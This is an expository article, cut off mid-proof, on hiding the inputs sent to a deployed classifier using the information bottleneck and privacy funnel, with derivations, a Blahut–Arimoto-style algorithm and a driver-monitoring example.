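# Hiding the inputs to a deployed classifier while keeping its outputs: the information-bottleneck approach

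## What is the data owner trying to do?

Input obfuscation lets a data owner get answers from a classifier that someone else runs without sending that party the raw data. Before an image, recording or text leaves the owner's device, a mapping turns it into another input that should get the same answer from the classifier but contain less information about the original. The information-bottleneck approach uses Claude Shannon's mutual information to measure how much the new input reveals about the original, and looks for the mapping that reveals the fewest bits of information at a given quality of answer.

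*Olympus* (Raval, Machanavajjhala and Pan, 2019) uses the example of a driver, Alice, whose phone runs a safety app that films her, sends the pictures to a neural network in the cloud, and warns her when she is distracted. Alice installed the app to detect when she is drowsy or inattentive, but she objects to the pictures also revealing her identity, race and gender, and she has no guarantee that the company ignores this information. She would like her phone to send something other than the pictures. The app must still detect when she looks away from the road, and it must work unmodified because Alice cannot rewrite it.

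### Who sees what

The data owner, Alice, holds the raw input X. A device she trusts maps X to a transformed input Z. The mapping may be random, and k(z|x) is the probability of sending z when the input is x. The receiver, here the app and the cloud service behind it, runs the deployed classifier on Z, which returns Ŷ. Y is the output the classifier would have given on X. In ordinary use nobody computes Y, since that would mean sending X. S is a private attribute of the person behind the data, such as Alice's identity.

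Fidelity means that Ŷ matches Y, whether or not Y was right. Raval and colleagues instead score their mappings against the true activity, and the two measures can differ. With a simple logistic-regression classifier on driver images, accuracy rose from 43% to 74% after obfuscation, so the output must have changed on at least 31% of the images. A driver might welcome the higher accuracy, but the new output is a poor copy of the deployed classifier's output.

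Raval and colleagues assume that the receiver is honest-but-curious, meaning that it runs the service as promised but tries to infer more from what it gets. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Pacifo*, make the same assumption for encrypted inference, reasoning that a party who broke the protocol would only make the inference fail, which helps neither side. The receiver may still keep every Z it gets. Raval and colleagues also grant it full access to the mapping, so it can transform its own examples and train a model to reverse the mapping. That seems right, since a company could install the obfuscation software on its own phones and film its own staff.

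Why not run the classifier on the phone? Raval and colleagues answer that the developer would have to change the app, and may not want to part with the model or may find the phone too weak for it. Encryption promises more than obfuscation does: with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, the server learns nothing about the input as long as a standard cryptographic problem stays hard, and only the client can read the result. The price is computing time and the provider's cooperation. Li and colleagues need 16.9 seconds for ResNet20, a light image classifier, where an earlier system took 368 seconds on one small image. Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026), in *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, average 8.86 seconds per image over a batch of 512, with about 99 GB of memory. (A mapping in one of Raval and colleagues' tests took about 8 milliseconds on a tablet.)

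Differential privacy reduces accuracy. Its local form adds enough randomness that no message is more than e^ε times as likely under one input as under any other. *Information Laundering for Model Privacy* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this guarantee needs no probability distribution for X, whereas mutual information does. But the guarantee also applies to inputs the classifier should tell apart, such as a distracted Alice and an attentive Alice. At ε = 1, a mapping can preserve a yes-or-no answer with probability at most e/(1+e), about 73%, if it must be equally accurate for both answers.

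### Counting what a message gives away

The entropy of a random quantity is the average uncertainty about it before anyone looks:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log 1/p(y)

H(Y) is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one bit is 0.693 nats. If Alice is distracted in half of all frames, H(Y) is 1 bit. If she is distracted in one frame out of ten, H(Y) = 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits, and if she is never distracted, H(Y) is zero. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) derives the formula from the problem of finding the shortest code for a stream of outcomes. If we treat frames as independent, a long record in which Alice is distracted one frame in ten can be compressed to a little under half a binary digit per frame.

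Mutual information is the drop in entropy that a message brings about:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Z. Suppose two sisters share a car equally, X is the sister driving, and Z is a message that names the driver but is wrong with probability q. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) gives I(X;Z) = 1 − h(q) for this symmetric binary case, where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q. The message carries 1 bit when q = 0, 0.531 bits when q = 0.1, 0.189 bits when q = 0.25, and none when q = 0.5. So even when the message carries less than a fifth of a bit, a receiver can pick the right sister three times out of four.

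The third quantity, KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log p(y)/q(y)

Suppose the classifier gives "distracted" a probability of 0.9 for the raw frame and 0.5 for the transformed one. Then D = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.737 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, but it is never negative and is zero only when the distributions agree. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) explains the divergence as surprise. A card player believes that a deck holds the four suits equally, but someone has removed all the black cards. The divergence is 0.69 nats, and after 100 draws the player sees a result that had a probability of around 10⁻³⁰ under the old belief.

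The number 0.531 has come up twice because mutual information is the average divergence of the receiver's new belief from the old one, taken over all the messages that might arrive. In the sisters example, a message that is wrong one time in ten moves the receiver's belief from 0.5 for each sister to 0.9 for the one it names and 0.1 for the other. This divergence is 0.531 bits whichever sister the message names, so the average is also 0.531 bits.

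### The least that an exact answer costs

The whole arrangement forms a chain, Y – X – Z – Ŷ. Each quantity in it depends on those further along only through its neighbour: the mapping works from X without consulting Y, and the classifier works from Z without access to X. For any such chain the data-processing inequality holds, which is the statement that processing cannot add information. Bédard's proof takes a few lines, and it carries over directly. Expand the information that Z carries about X and Y together in two ways:

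I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

Once X is known, Y adds no information about Z, so I(Y;Z|X) = 0. The chain rule then gives I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y). Since I(X;Z|Y) cannot be negative, I(X;Z) ≥ I(Y;Z). The same argument applied to the chain Y → Z → Ŷ gives I(Y;Z) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ).

Now suppose that the classifier is deterministic, so that the same input always gets the same label, and that the owner insists on exact fidelity. Ŷ then equals Y every time, seeing one removes all doubt about the other, and I(Y;Ŷ) = H(Y). Putting the pieces together:

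I(X;Z) ≥ I(Y;Z) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ) = H(Y)

No mapping, however clever, gets exact answers for fewer than H(Y) bits. (If the classifier draws its output at random, the natural demand is that Ŷ should have the same distribution as Y for each raw input, and the floor drops to I(X;Y), which is H(Y) minus the classifier's own randomness.)

This floor is very low for a classifier that returns only a label. One of the datasets that Raval and colleagues use has ten driver activities, so H(Y) is at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A picture of 80 by 60 pixels with 256 grey levels can hold up to 38,400 bits, so in principle nearly all of it could be removed. If the service instead returns a detailed list of scores, Y is the whole list, and its entropy may be much larger.

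Because I(Y;Z|X) is zero, the two expansions reduce to I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y), which separates what the owner must reveal from what she might keep private. The term I(Y;Z) is the information the message reveals about the answer, and exact fidelity fixes it at H(Y). The term I(X;Z|Y) is everything else the message reveals about the picture, and a good mapping can reduce it.

### The information bottleneck, and a decoder that nobody can change

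Trading information about X against information about Y is an older idea than its use for privacy. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a principled way to summarise a signal. Speech was one of their examples: a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet keeps the words. Earlier theory asked the engineer to say in advance how bad each distortion of the signal was, and for speech nobody really knows. Tishby and colleagues let a second variable decide what matters. Given the joint distribution of X and Y, they look for a random summary Z that keeps information about Y and drops the rest. With the penalty weight β on I(X;Z), the objective is to choose k(z|x) so as to maximise

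I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

An expression of this kind, which adds a weighted penalty for one quantity to a score for another, is a Lagrangian. At β = 0 there is no reason to hide anything, and a large enough β pushes every input to the same message, although for a deterministic classifier changing β does not reach every trade-off in between. (Tishby and colleagues put the multiplier on I(Y;Z), so their β is the inverse of this one.)

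The deployed classifier departs from this scheme at one point. In the bottleneck method, whoever reads Z interprets it in the best possible way, by Bayes' rule:

p(y|z) = (1/p(z)) Σₓ p(y|x) k(z|x) p(x)

The designer's choice of k determines this decoder, and the messages can be arbitrary labels, such as numbers or colours. Alice can't use arbitrary labels, because her decoder is a neural network trained on pictures of drivers and Z must be an input that it accepts. This is why Raval and colleagues' mapping takes each input to another point in the same input space.

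This also makes I(Y;Z) the wrong measure of usefulness. The phone could send a stock photograph of a distracted driver whenever the classifier would call Alice attentive, and one of an attentive driver whenever it would call her distracted. The message would then determine Y completely, so I(Y;Z) = H(Y). A bottleneck decoder would recover Y by swapping the two labels, but the deployed classifier would be wrong on every frame.

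So fidelity has to compare outputs with outputs. Wang and colleagues have an objective that does this, although they designed it to protect a model from its users rather than users from a model. Write c(y|x) for the probability that the classifier returns y on input x, and ĉ(y|x) = Σ_z k(z|x) c(y|z) for the same probability once the mapping sits in front of it. In the version of their method that alters only the input, the task is to choose k(z|x) so as to minimise

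E[D(c(·|X) ‖ ĉ(·|X))] + β I(X;Z)

where E is the average over raw inputs. The penalty is the bottleneck's. The loss is the KL divergence between what the classifier does on raw inputs and what it does on transformed ones, and the decoder c is no longer open to choice.

### Hiding the picture, or hiding the driver

The penalty I(X;Z) counts all information about the picture equally, whereas Alice complained specifically about identity, race and gender. People often confuse these two aims, and a toy example shows the difference. Suppose X consists of three independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1: whether the driver is distracted (Y, which the classifier returns), the driver's gender (S), and whether there is a passenger (P). We say a message keeps the answer if it determines Y.

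| Message Z | I(X;Z), bits | I(S;Z), bits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y alone | 1 | 0 | kept |
| S alone | 1 | 1 | lost |
| Y and P | 2 | 0 | kept |
| Y and S | 2 | 1 | kept |

Sending S alone scores as well on I(X;Z) as sending Y alone, but it reveals exactly what Alice wanted to hide. If she sends Y and P, the receiver learns nothing about gender but still learns that she has company.

The two aims are connected. S affects Z only through X, so the data-processing inequality gives I(S;Z) ≤ I(X;Z). A small I(X;Z) therefore limits what the receiver can learn about any attribute, including those that nobody thought to list. But this limit can be too loose to help. The dataset with ten driver activities also has ten drivers, so a budget of 3.32 bits, enough to convey any of the activities, is also enough to identify the driver. Combining a tight budget with exact fidelity protects her. If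 the answer uses the whole budget, I(X;Z|Y) is zero, and the message reveals nothing about her beyond what the answer itself reveals.

*From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) considers how to hide a named attribute, S. A user wants to share data X with an analyst who will provide a service but may also exploit the data to infer S. The privacy funnel is the problem of choosing a mapping from X to the released data Z that minimises I(S;Z) while keeping I(X;Z) at or above some level R. In the paper's test on US census records, X is age, gender and education, and S is age and income. The information bottleneck minimises I(X;Z), but the user of a privacy funnel wants it large, because the service is supposed to benefit from knowing about X in general. Alice wants only one answer and does not want to disclose anything more.

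*Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) shows that the bottleneck and the funnel trace two edges of one region. For a fixed I(X;Z), the bottleneck gives the most that Z can reveal about a second variable, and the funnel gives the least. In the toy picture, with gender as the second variable and I(X;Z) fixed at 2 bits, the most Z can reveal about gender is 1 bit (send Y and S) and the least is zero (send Y and P).

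Makhdoumi and colleagues also give a reason for measuring the leak about S with mutual information. If an adversary's loss from guessing S is at most L in absolute value, seeing Z reduces the average loss by at most 2√2 · L · √I(S;Z), with I(S;Z) in nats. Because of the square root, this guarantee is weak unless I(S;Z) is very small. At I(S;Z) = 0.01 nats and L = 1, the bound still allows a reduction of 0.28.

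Hiding a named attribute is easier in one way, because the rest of the picture can stay. But the owner has to know which attributes to list, and she needs data from which to learn how they show up in X. Cutting out the obvious part is not enough. Raval and colleagues cite work in which machines identified people with blurred faces, helped by clothing and surroundings. Their own system keeps the answer of a particular app, as the bottleneck with a fixed decoder does, and also hides attributes that the user names, as the funnel does, by training the mapping against a simulated attacker. Its objective has no I(X;Z) term, so whether Alice has a passenger is protected only if she lists that attribute or the mapping happens to discard it.

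## What is the best possible mapping?

The best mapping is the k that minimises the input-only objective of Wang and colleagues, called L(k) from here on:

L(k) = Σₓ p(x) D(c(·|x) ‖ ĉ(·|x)) + β I(X;Z)

The first term, the fidelity loss, compares the classifier's response to the raw input, c(y|x), with its response to the mapped input, ĉ(y|x) = Σ_z k(z|x) c(y|z).

Wang and colleagues wrote for a model owner who fears that a customer will collect enough pairs of queries and answers to rebuild the model. The owner alters each query before it reaches the model, so that the pairs no longer describe the model exactly. In that setting, I(X;Z) only limits how closely the altered query follows the real one. It protects nobody's data, because the customer already knows X. The mathematics stays the same if the mapping runs on Alice's phone instead of the company's server, but I(X;Z) then measures how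 much information about X leaves the phone. Unlike the model owner, Alice does not know c, because she can learn about the classifier only by sending it inputs.

The paper's experiments are of little help to her because they all altered the model's outputs and left its inputs alone. They used newsgroup posts, life expectancy data, breast cancer records and a synthetic dataset. (Even for the original purpose, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) find that an attacker can easily rebuild a model if its owner only adds independent noise to the outputs.) The case for the input mapping therefore rests on the theory.

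### Deriving the condition

We assume that X and Z can each take finitely many values, as digital pictures do, and we use natural logarithms. We want to know how L changes when k(z|x), the probability of sending z for the input x, increases slightly.

Start with the fidelity loss. The classifier's own probabilities c(y|x) do not depend on k, so the only part that changes is −Σ p(x) c(y|x) ln ĉ(y|x), summed over x and y. Raising k(z|x) raises ĉ(y|x) at the rate c(y|z). The derivative of the loss is therefore −p(x) r(x,z), where

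r(x,z) = Σ_y c(y|x) c(y|z) / ĉ(y|x)

For the penalty, write the mutual information as

I(X;Z) = Σ p(x) k(z|x) ln [k(z|x)/p(z)]

where p(z) = Σₓ p(x) k(z|x) is the overall frequency of the message z. Raising k(z|x) changes the sum in three ways. The weight in front of the logarithm grows, which contributes p(x) ln [k(z|x)/p(z)]. The numerator inside the logarithm grows, which contributes p(x). The frequency p(z) also grows, and this contributes −p(x). The last two contributions cancel, so the derivative of the penalty is β p(x) ln [k(z|x)/p(z)].

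The probabilities k(z|x) must add up to 1 for each x. A Lagrange multiplier λ(x) enforces this by adding λ(x)(Σ_z k(z|x) − 1) to the objective for each x. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−p(x) r(x,z) + β p(x) ln [k(z|x)/p(z)] + λ(x) = 0

Solving for k(z|x), and choosing λ(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the optimality condition:

k(z|x) = p(z) exp{r(x,z)/β} / N(x), with N(x) = Σ_z p(z) exp{r(x,z)/β}

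This agrees with the condition Wang and colleagues derive. The best mapping must satisfy it, but it is not yet a formula for that mapping, because p(z) and ĉ on the right-hand side both depend on k.

The factor p(z) gives more weight to messages that are already common. When many different inputs lead to the same message, the receiver learns little about which input produced it. The exponential factor shifts probability towards messages that lead to the right answer for this x. Wang and colleagues interpret r(x,z) as an average likelihood ratio, where a high value means that z can replace x without making the original answers less likely.

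The denominator of r(x,z) matters too. Suppose the classifier calls a raw frame distracted with probability 0.9, but through the current mapping it does so with probability only 0.6. A stock picture that it always calls distracted scores 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and one that it always calls attentive scores 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If the mapping uses only these two pictures, their average score is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1. That is no accident. Averaged over the messages actually sent for an input, r(x,z) always equals 1, since

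Σ_z k(z|x) r(x,z) = Σ_y c(y|x) ĉ(y|x)/ĉ(y|x) = 1

A score above 1 means that a message produces answers the mapping currently gives too rarely. At β = 1, the condition would weight the distracted picture more heavily than the attentive one by a factor of e^1.25, about 3.5, in addition to weighting them by their frequencies. At β = 0.5, the factor would be about 12.

### What happens at the extremes

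As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and k(z|x) approaches p(z), so the message depends less and less on the input. Substituting the condition into the definition of mutual information gives I(X;Z) = 1/β − E[ln N(X)]. Since N(x) is at least 1, the best mapping sends at most 1/β nats about the input.

The best uninformative mapping sends inputs that make the classifier's answers occur at their usual rates. If Alice is distracted in one frame out of ten, her phone should send a picture of a distracted driver one time in ten, at random. Always sending a picture of an attentive driver would match the true output more often (90% of the time instead of 82%), but it would make the KL divergence infinite because it gives zero probability to an answer that does occur. An owner who cares only about the number of wrong answers would want a different loss.

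As β shrinks towards zero, the best mapping approaches exact fidelity, and among the exact mappings it approaches one that sends the least information. At β = 0 there is no penalty for sending information, so no mapping does better than sending the raw picture. An owner who wants exact answers should therefore use a very small β rather than zero.

### Why passing the test is enough

A mapping that satisfies the condition on derivatives is a global minimum of L, not just a local one, because L is convex. Convexity means that mixing two mappings never gives a worse value than the average of their two values. The phone can mix two mappings by tossing a hidden coin for each picture to decide which one to run. The response ĉ of the mixture is then the average of the two responses, and since −ln is convex, the fidelity loss is at most the average of the two losses.

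The penalty is convex for a similar reason. I(X;Z) is the average of D(k(·|x) ‖ p) over raw inputs, and both k(·|x) and p mix in the same proportion. KL divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, a standard fact that *A Bregman Proximal Perspective on Classical and Quantum Blahut-Arimoto Algorithms* (He, Saunderson and Fawzi, 2023) builds on. This means that a receiver who can't see the coin learns no more about the raw input than one who can.

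Wang and colleagues offer a proof that the minimum is global when the owner alters only the outputs of a deterministic classifier, and they say the same technique works for inputs. However, their proof checks the second derivatives for one pair of variables at a time, which does not establish convexity in all the variables together. The coin argument avoids this problem and also covers randomized classifiers. When the owner alters both inputs and outputs, the two mappings are multiplied together, and Wang and colleagues claim only a local minimum.

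Alice's problem is easier than the original bottleneck, even though she has less freedom, because her classifier is fixed. In the bottleneck method, the decoder adapts to every change in the mapping k, and the objective contains −I(Y;Z). Since I(Y;Z) is convex in k, subtracting it makes the objective non-convex.

A mapping can still meet the condition without being the best one. A message that the mapping never sends has p(z) = 0 and k(z|x) = 0, so it satisfies the condition automatically, however useful it might be. Suppose distracted and attentive frames are equally common, the classifier is certain about every real frame, and it returns each label half the time on a plain grey picture. If Alice always sends the grey picture, it scores r = 1 for every input and the condition holds at every β, even if a message she never sends would be more useful.

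We therefore need an inequality for unused messages. For every allowed z, the best mapping must satisfy

T(z) = Σₓ p(x) exp{r(x,z)/β} / N(x) ≤ 1

with equality for every message in use. If T(z) is above 1 for some unused z, then sending it occasionally, to the inputs it suits best, lowers L. Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Block Hierarchy for Rate-Distortion and Dispersion of Binary Markov Sources*, uses a test of the same form to decide which words an optimal lossy code should contain. When Alice always sends grey, a stock picture of a distracted driver scores 2 for distracted frames and 0 for attentive ones, and N(x) = e^(1/β). This makes T equal to (e^(1/β) + e^(−1/β))/2, which is above 1 at any finite β and is 1.54 at β = 1. So always sending grey is never optimal. Because L is convex, a mapping that passes both the equality and the inequality is a global minimum.

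### Computing the mapping

The difficulty in solving the condition directly is that p(z) depends on the whole mapping. The usual remedy is to treat the message frequencies as a separate unknown, h(z), and to improve k and h in turn. He and colleagues describe this as alternating optimisation, the idea behind the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which computes the limits of data compression and of noisy channels. For the present objective it runs as follows:

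1. Give every allowed message a positive frequency h(z), for instance the same for all.
2. For each x separately, find the k(·|x) that satisfies k(z|x) = h(z) exp{r(x,z)/β} / N(x), using h in N(x) as well and the new k when computing ĉ.
3. Set h(z) = Σₓ p(x) k(z|x), and return to step 2 until h stops changing.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can raise the objective. Each pass through step 2 amounts to minimising L plus β times the divergence of the new message frequencies from the old ones. Together with convexity, this implies that after T rounds from a uniform start over M messages, L is within β ln(M)/T of its minimum. With ten messages and β = 1, L is within 0.023 nats of its minimum after a hundred rounds.

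Step 2 differs from the algorithm that Wang and colleagues print. Theirs computes ĉ from the previous round's mapping, which saves solving an equation for each x, but the result is not the minimum that their convergence proof assumes, and the algorithm can fail to converge. Suppose there are ten equally common labels (one of Raval and colleagues' datasets has ten driver activities), with one stock picture for each label and β = 1. The best mapping keeps the original label with probability 0.476. With the printed update, starting from a uniform mapping, this probability ends up oscillating between about 0.28 and 0.80.

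Work by He and colleagues helps to explain the failure. They show that Blahut–Arimoto is a case of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent that suits probabilities because it multiplies them by factors instead of adding corrections. As in gradient descent, too large a step overshoots. The update printed by Wang and colleagues is mirror descent on L with step size 1/β. *Efficient Computation of the Quantum Rate-Distortion Function* (2023) uses a bound on the curvature of mutual information that makes this step safe when the rest of the objective is linear in k. The fidelity loss here is not linear in k, and its curvature becomes very large when ĉ gives a correct answer a small probability.

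A shorter step fixes the problem in this example. If each round uses the geometric mean of the old mapping and the printed update, rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of keeping the label reaches 0.476 within five rounds. Solving step 2 exactly is generally safer because it doesn't require choosing a step size.

### A classifier that always gives the same label

Now let the classifier be deterministic, so that it gives each input one label, f(x). Let q(x) be the probability that the mapping keeps the label of x. A message with the same label as x then scores r(x,z) = 1/q(x), and a message with any other label scores zero. The condition becomes

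k(z|x) = p(z) exp{1/(β q(x))} / N(x) if f(z) = f(x), and p(z)/N(x) otherwise

Nothing on the right depends on the raw picture except its label and q(x), and q(x) turns out to depend only on the label as well. If P is the overall share of messages that carry the label f(x), adding up the probabilities gives

q/(1−q) = [P/(1−P)] exp{1/(βq)}

The left side rises with q and the right side falls, so the equation has exactly one solution, which is the same for every picture with that label.

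The best mapping therefore works in two stages. First, the phone finds the raw picture's label and randomly selects a label to send, which sometimes differs from the original. Then it sends a stock picture to which the classifier assigns the selected label. The phone could store one stock picture for each label, or store a thousand and choose among them at random, as long as the choice doesn't depend on anything else about the raw picture.

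The same result can be proved without calculus. For any mapping and each original label, we can compute how often the classifier returns each label through the mapping, averaged over all the raw pictures with that original label. A second mapping can then draw labels at these average rates and send the corresponding stock pictures. The loss on a raw picture is −ln q(x), and because −ln is convex, replacing the individual values of q(x) with their average cannot raise the average loss. The second mapping sends I(Y;Ŷ) of information, since its message depends on the raw picture only through the drawn label. By the data-processing inequality, the first mapping sends at least that much. The second mapping therefore has no greater loss and sends no more information than the first, so it is at least as good for every β.

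With stock pictures, I(X;Z|Y) is zero, so the pictures reveal Alice's face, her car and her passenger only to the extent that being distracted is a clue to them. As β approaches zero, the phone stops altering labels and the leak approaches H(Y), so the minimum leak for exact answers can be reached.

The result also shows how little β does for Alice here. The stock pictures already hide everything except the answer, and a larger β only adds errors to the answer. If she does not mind the company knowing whether she is distracted, which is what she is asking it to find out, she has no reason to raise β above a very small value. (The phone also has to know the label before it can choose a stock picture, which makes one wonder why it would send anything.)

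### Two equally common labels

The simplest case puts numbers on this. Suppose that half of all frames are distracted and half are attentive. By symmetry, both labels have the same probability q of being kept and P is 1/2. The fidelity loss is −ln q and the leak is the 1 − h(q) bits of the sisters example, so in nats we want to minimise

L(q) = −ln q + β [ln 2 + q ln q + (1−q) ln(1−q)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

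ln(q/(1−q)) = 1/(βq)

which is the general equation with P = 1/2. It is easiest to choose q and read off β = 1/(q ln(q/(1−q))). For q = 0.9, ln 9 = 2.197, so β = 1/(0.9 × 2.197) = 0.506.

| β | Label kept, q | Fidelity loss, bits | I(X;Z), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.03 |

At β = 1, L is 0.693 nats whether the mapping always keeps the label or chooses it by a coin toss. Keeping the label 78% of the time lowers L to 0.415 nats. The grey picture is still available, but its value of T is 0.83, so the best mapping does not use it.

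This trade-off is poor for a safety app. To cut the leak from 1 bit to about half a bit, Alice has to accept a wrong answer on one frame in ten, and to cut it to a quarter of a bit, on more than one in five. In return, the receiver is only less sure whether she was distracted.

The table also links the penalty weight to local differential privacy. Each message is q/(1−q) times as likely under the label it carries as under the other label, and by the equation above this ratio equals exp{1/(βq)}. The mapping therefore satisfies local differential privacy with ε = 1/(βq), which is about 1.28 at β = 1. In this symmetric case, limiting the average information also limits what each message can reveal.

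For any positive, finite β, the best q lies strictly between 1/2 and 1. It stays above 1/2 because raising q slightly from that point leaks only about 2(q − 1/2)² nats, while the fidelity loss falls in direct proportion to the increase. In the original bottleneck, by contrast, a large enough β makes the message carry no information. The best q stays below 1 because the penalty's slope becomes infinite at q = 1. When the labels are not equally common, each has its own q, and a rare label is kept less often than a common one.

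### Judging the average answer or each answer

The fidelity loss compares c(·|x) with ĉ(·|x), and ĉ is an average over all the messages the phone might have sent. This is more lenient than judging each message separately. KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so

D(c(·|x) ‖ ĉ(·|x)) ≤ Σ_z k(z|x) D(c(·|x) ‖ c(·|z))

The right-hand side charges for every query whose response differs from the original one, even if the differences cancel out on average.

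Suppose the classifier outputs the probability that Alice is distracted, not just a label. Half of the frames score 0.9 and the other half score 0.1. The phone also has stock pictures that score 1 or 0. For a frame that scores 0.9, the phone can send a picture that scores 1 nine times in ten and one that scores 0 the rest of the time. For a frame that scores 0.1, it can do the reverse. The average response is then exactly right, so the fidelity loss is zero, and the leak is 0.531 bits. If the response to every query has to match, the phone must send a picture with the same score as the frame. The message then reveals which kind of frame it was, and the leak is one bit.

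The right standard depends on what the service returns. If it draws one label at random from its probabilities, the averaged standard is fair, since for any given frame Alice gets each label exactly as often as she would have without the mapping. If it returns the probabilities themselves, she sees 1 or 0 where she should have seen 0.9, even though the measured loss is zero, so we should treat the whole list of probabilities as the output Y.

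Judging each query separately also gives a simpler solution. With the right-hand side of the inequality as the loss, the condition becomes

k(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp{−D(c(·|x) ‖ c(·|z))/β}

*Log-Likelihood Loss for Semantic Compression* (2026) derives this exponential form for distortion measures in general, but notes that the form alone does not guarantee consistent message frequencies p(z). The exponent no longer contains ĉ, so the ordinary Blahut–Arimoto update is exact and the step-size problem disappears. For a deterministic classifier, the divergence between two different labels is infinite and the exponential is zero, so the phone never alters a label, whatever the value of β. The errors in the table for two labels therefore come from judging the average.

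### Other measures of the leak

Mutual information is one way to measure what a message reveals. Jin and Lai, in *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off of Inference as Service*, allow many others, and they take the data owner's side from the start. In the notation used here, they look for the mapping that maximises

I(Y;Z) − β E[f(p(z)/k(z|x))]

where f is a strictly convex function. Choosing f = −ln turns the penalty into I(X;Z) and recovers the information bottleneck. Other choices give the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the Le Cam divergence and the squared Hellinger distance, which are all ways of measuring how far the message probabilities for one input lie from the overall frequencies.

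The choice of privacy measure affects the shape of the best mapping. Let D be the divergence between the answer probabilities given the raw input and those given the message. For mutual information, the probability of a message is proportional to p(z) exp(−D/β). For Jensen–Shannon, Jin and Lai's *Privacy-Accuracy Trade-off of Inference as Service* derives p(z)/(exp{D/β + μ(x)} − 1), where μ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This gives relatively more weight to the messages whose answers match best than the exponential does. The paper's Le Cam formula involves an inverse square root and reaches zero at a finite D, so it rules out messages whose answers differ too much from those given the raw input, whereas the exponential only makes them rare.

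Jin and Lai measure accuracy by I(Y;Z), which assumes that the server interprets each message as well as possible. This makes their problem non-convex, so they expect to find only local maxima. In their numerical example, which has ten possible inputs and three possible answers, the Jensen–Shannon and Le Cam measures led to different mappings at β = 8, and Jin and Lai conclude that the measure should suit the task. They also report that their algorithm beats gradient ascent. With the Le Cam measure it reached −6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, while gradient ascent stopped between −0.235 and −0.317 or diverged. But a mapping that ignores its input scores exactly zero on this objective, so the algorithm did no better than a mapping that sends no useful information.

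With a fixed, deterministic classifier, the choice of measure matters less. Every measure in this family obeys a data-processing inequality, so the argument for stock pictures still holds. The phone draws a label, then sends a picture that is otherwise unrelated to the raw one. Only the rates at which the phone alters labels can differ between measures. When two labels are equally common, a single number q describes the whole mapping, so changing the measure has the same effect as rescaling β. At β = 1, the Le Cam penalty gives q = 0.90 and mutual information gives 0.78, but mutual information also gives 0.90 if β is set to 0.51.

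## Can every trade-off be reached by changing the penalty weight?

Suppose Alice wants her phone to reveal no more than half a bit per frame. She can look directly for the mapping that gives the best answers within that limit. Or she can pick a penalty weight β, find the best mapping for that weight, measure the leak, and try another β if the leak is too large or too small. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, note that users of the information bottleneck almost always vary β, because a limit on I(X;Z) is awkward to impose directly. They prove that varying β cannot reach every trade-off when Y is a deterministic function of X, as it is for a deployed classifier that always gives the same input the same label.

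### Why a sweep should work

For the standard bottleneck, whose decoder reads each message in the best possible way, the budget version of the problem is

F(r) = max I(Y;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ r

We can plot F as a curve, with the leak I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and the information about the answer, I(Y;Z), on the vertical axis. The weighted objective I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z) is constant along any line of slope β. To maximise it, we slide such a line upwards to the last position where it still touches the curve. A shallow line last touches the curve far to the right, where the leak is large, and a steep one near the origin.

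Asoodeh and Calmon show that F is concave, so at every point on the curve there is a line that touches it without crossing it. F is concave because the phone can toss a weighted coin to choose between two mappings and send the result with the message. Both kinds of information are then weighted averages of their values under the two mappings, so every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. If the curve also has no straight segments, a line of a given slope touches it at only one point, and varying β traces the whole curve.

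This does happen when the classifier is noisy. Suppose raw inputs are of two equally common kinds, and the classifier returns the wrong label for the kind with probability δ. The best message names the kind and is wrong with probability q. It disagrees with the classifier's output with probability p = δ + (1−2δ)q, and the weight that makes it optimal is

β = (1−2δ) ln((1−p)/p) / ln((1−q)/q)

At δ = 0.1, lowering β from 0.64 to 0 raises the leak from zero to one bit, and β = 0.55 gives about half a bit. At δ = 0, however, p equals q, and the formula gives β = 1 for every q.

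### A straight line with one corner

For any deterministic classifier, I(Y;Z) can exceed neither I(X;Z), by the data-processing inequality, nor H(Y). Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the best mappings reach whichever limit is lower:

F(r) = min{r, H(Y)}

The curve rises with slope 1 until I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) both equal H(Y), then stays flat. The phone can reach the sloping part by sending the answer with probability α and a constant otherwise. If the constant is a blank that can't be mistaken for an answer, both quantities equal αH(Y). When Alice is distracted in one frame out of ten, H(Y) is 0.469 bits, and α = 1/2 makes both 0.234 bits.

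The proof that a sweep fails takes two inequalities. For β between 0 and 1,

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1−β) I(Y;Z) ≤ (1−β) H(Y)

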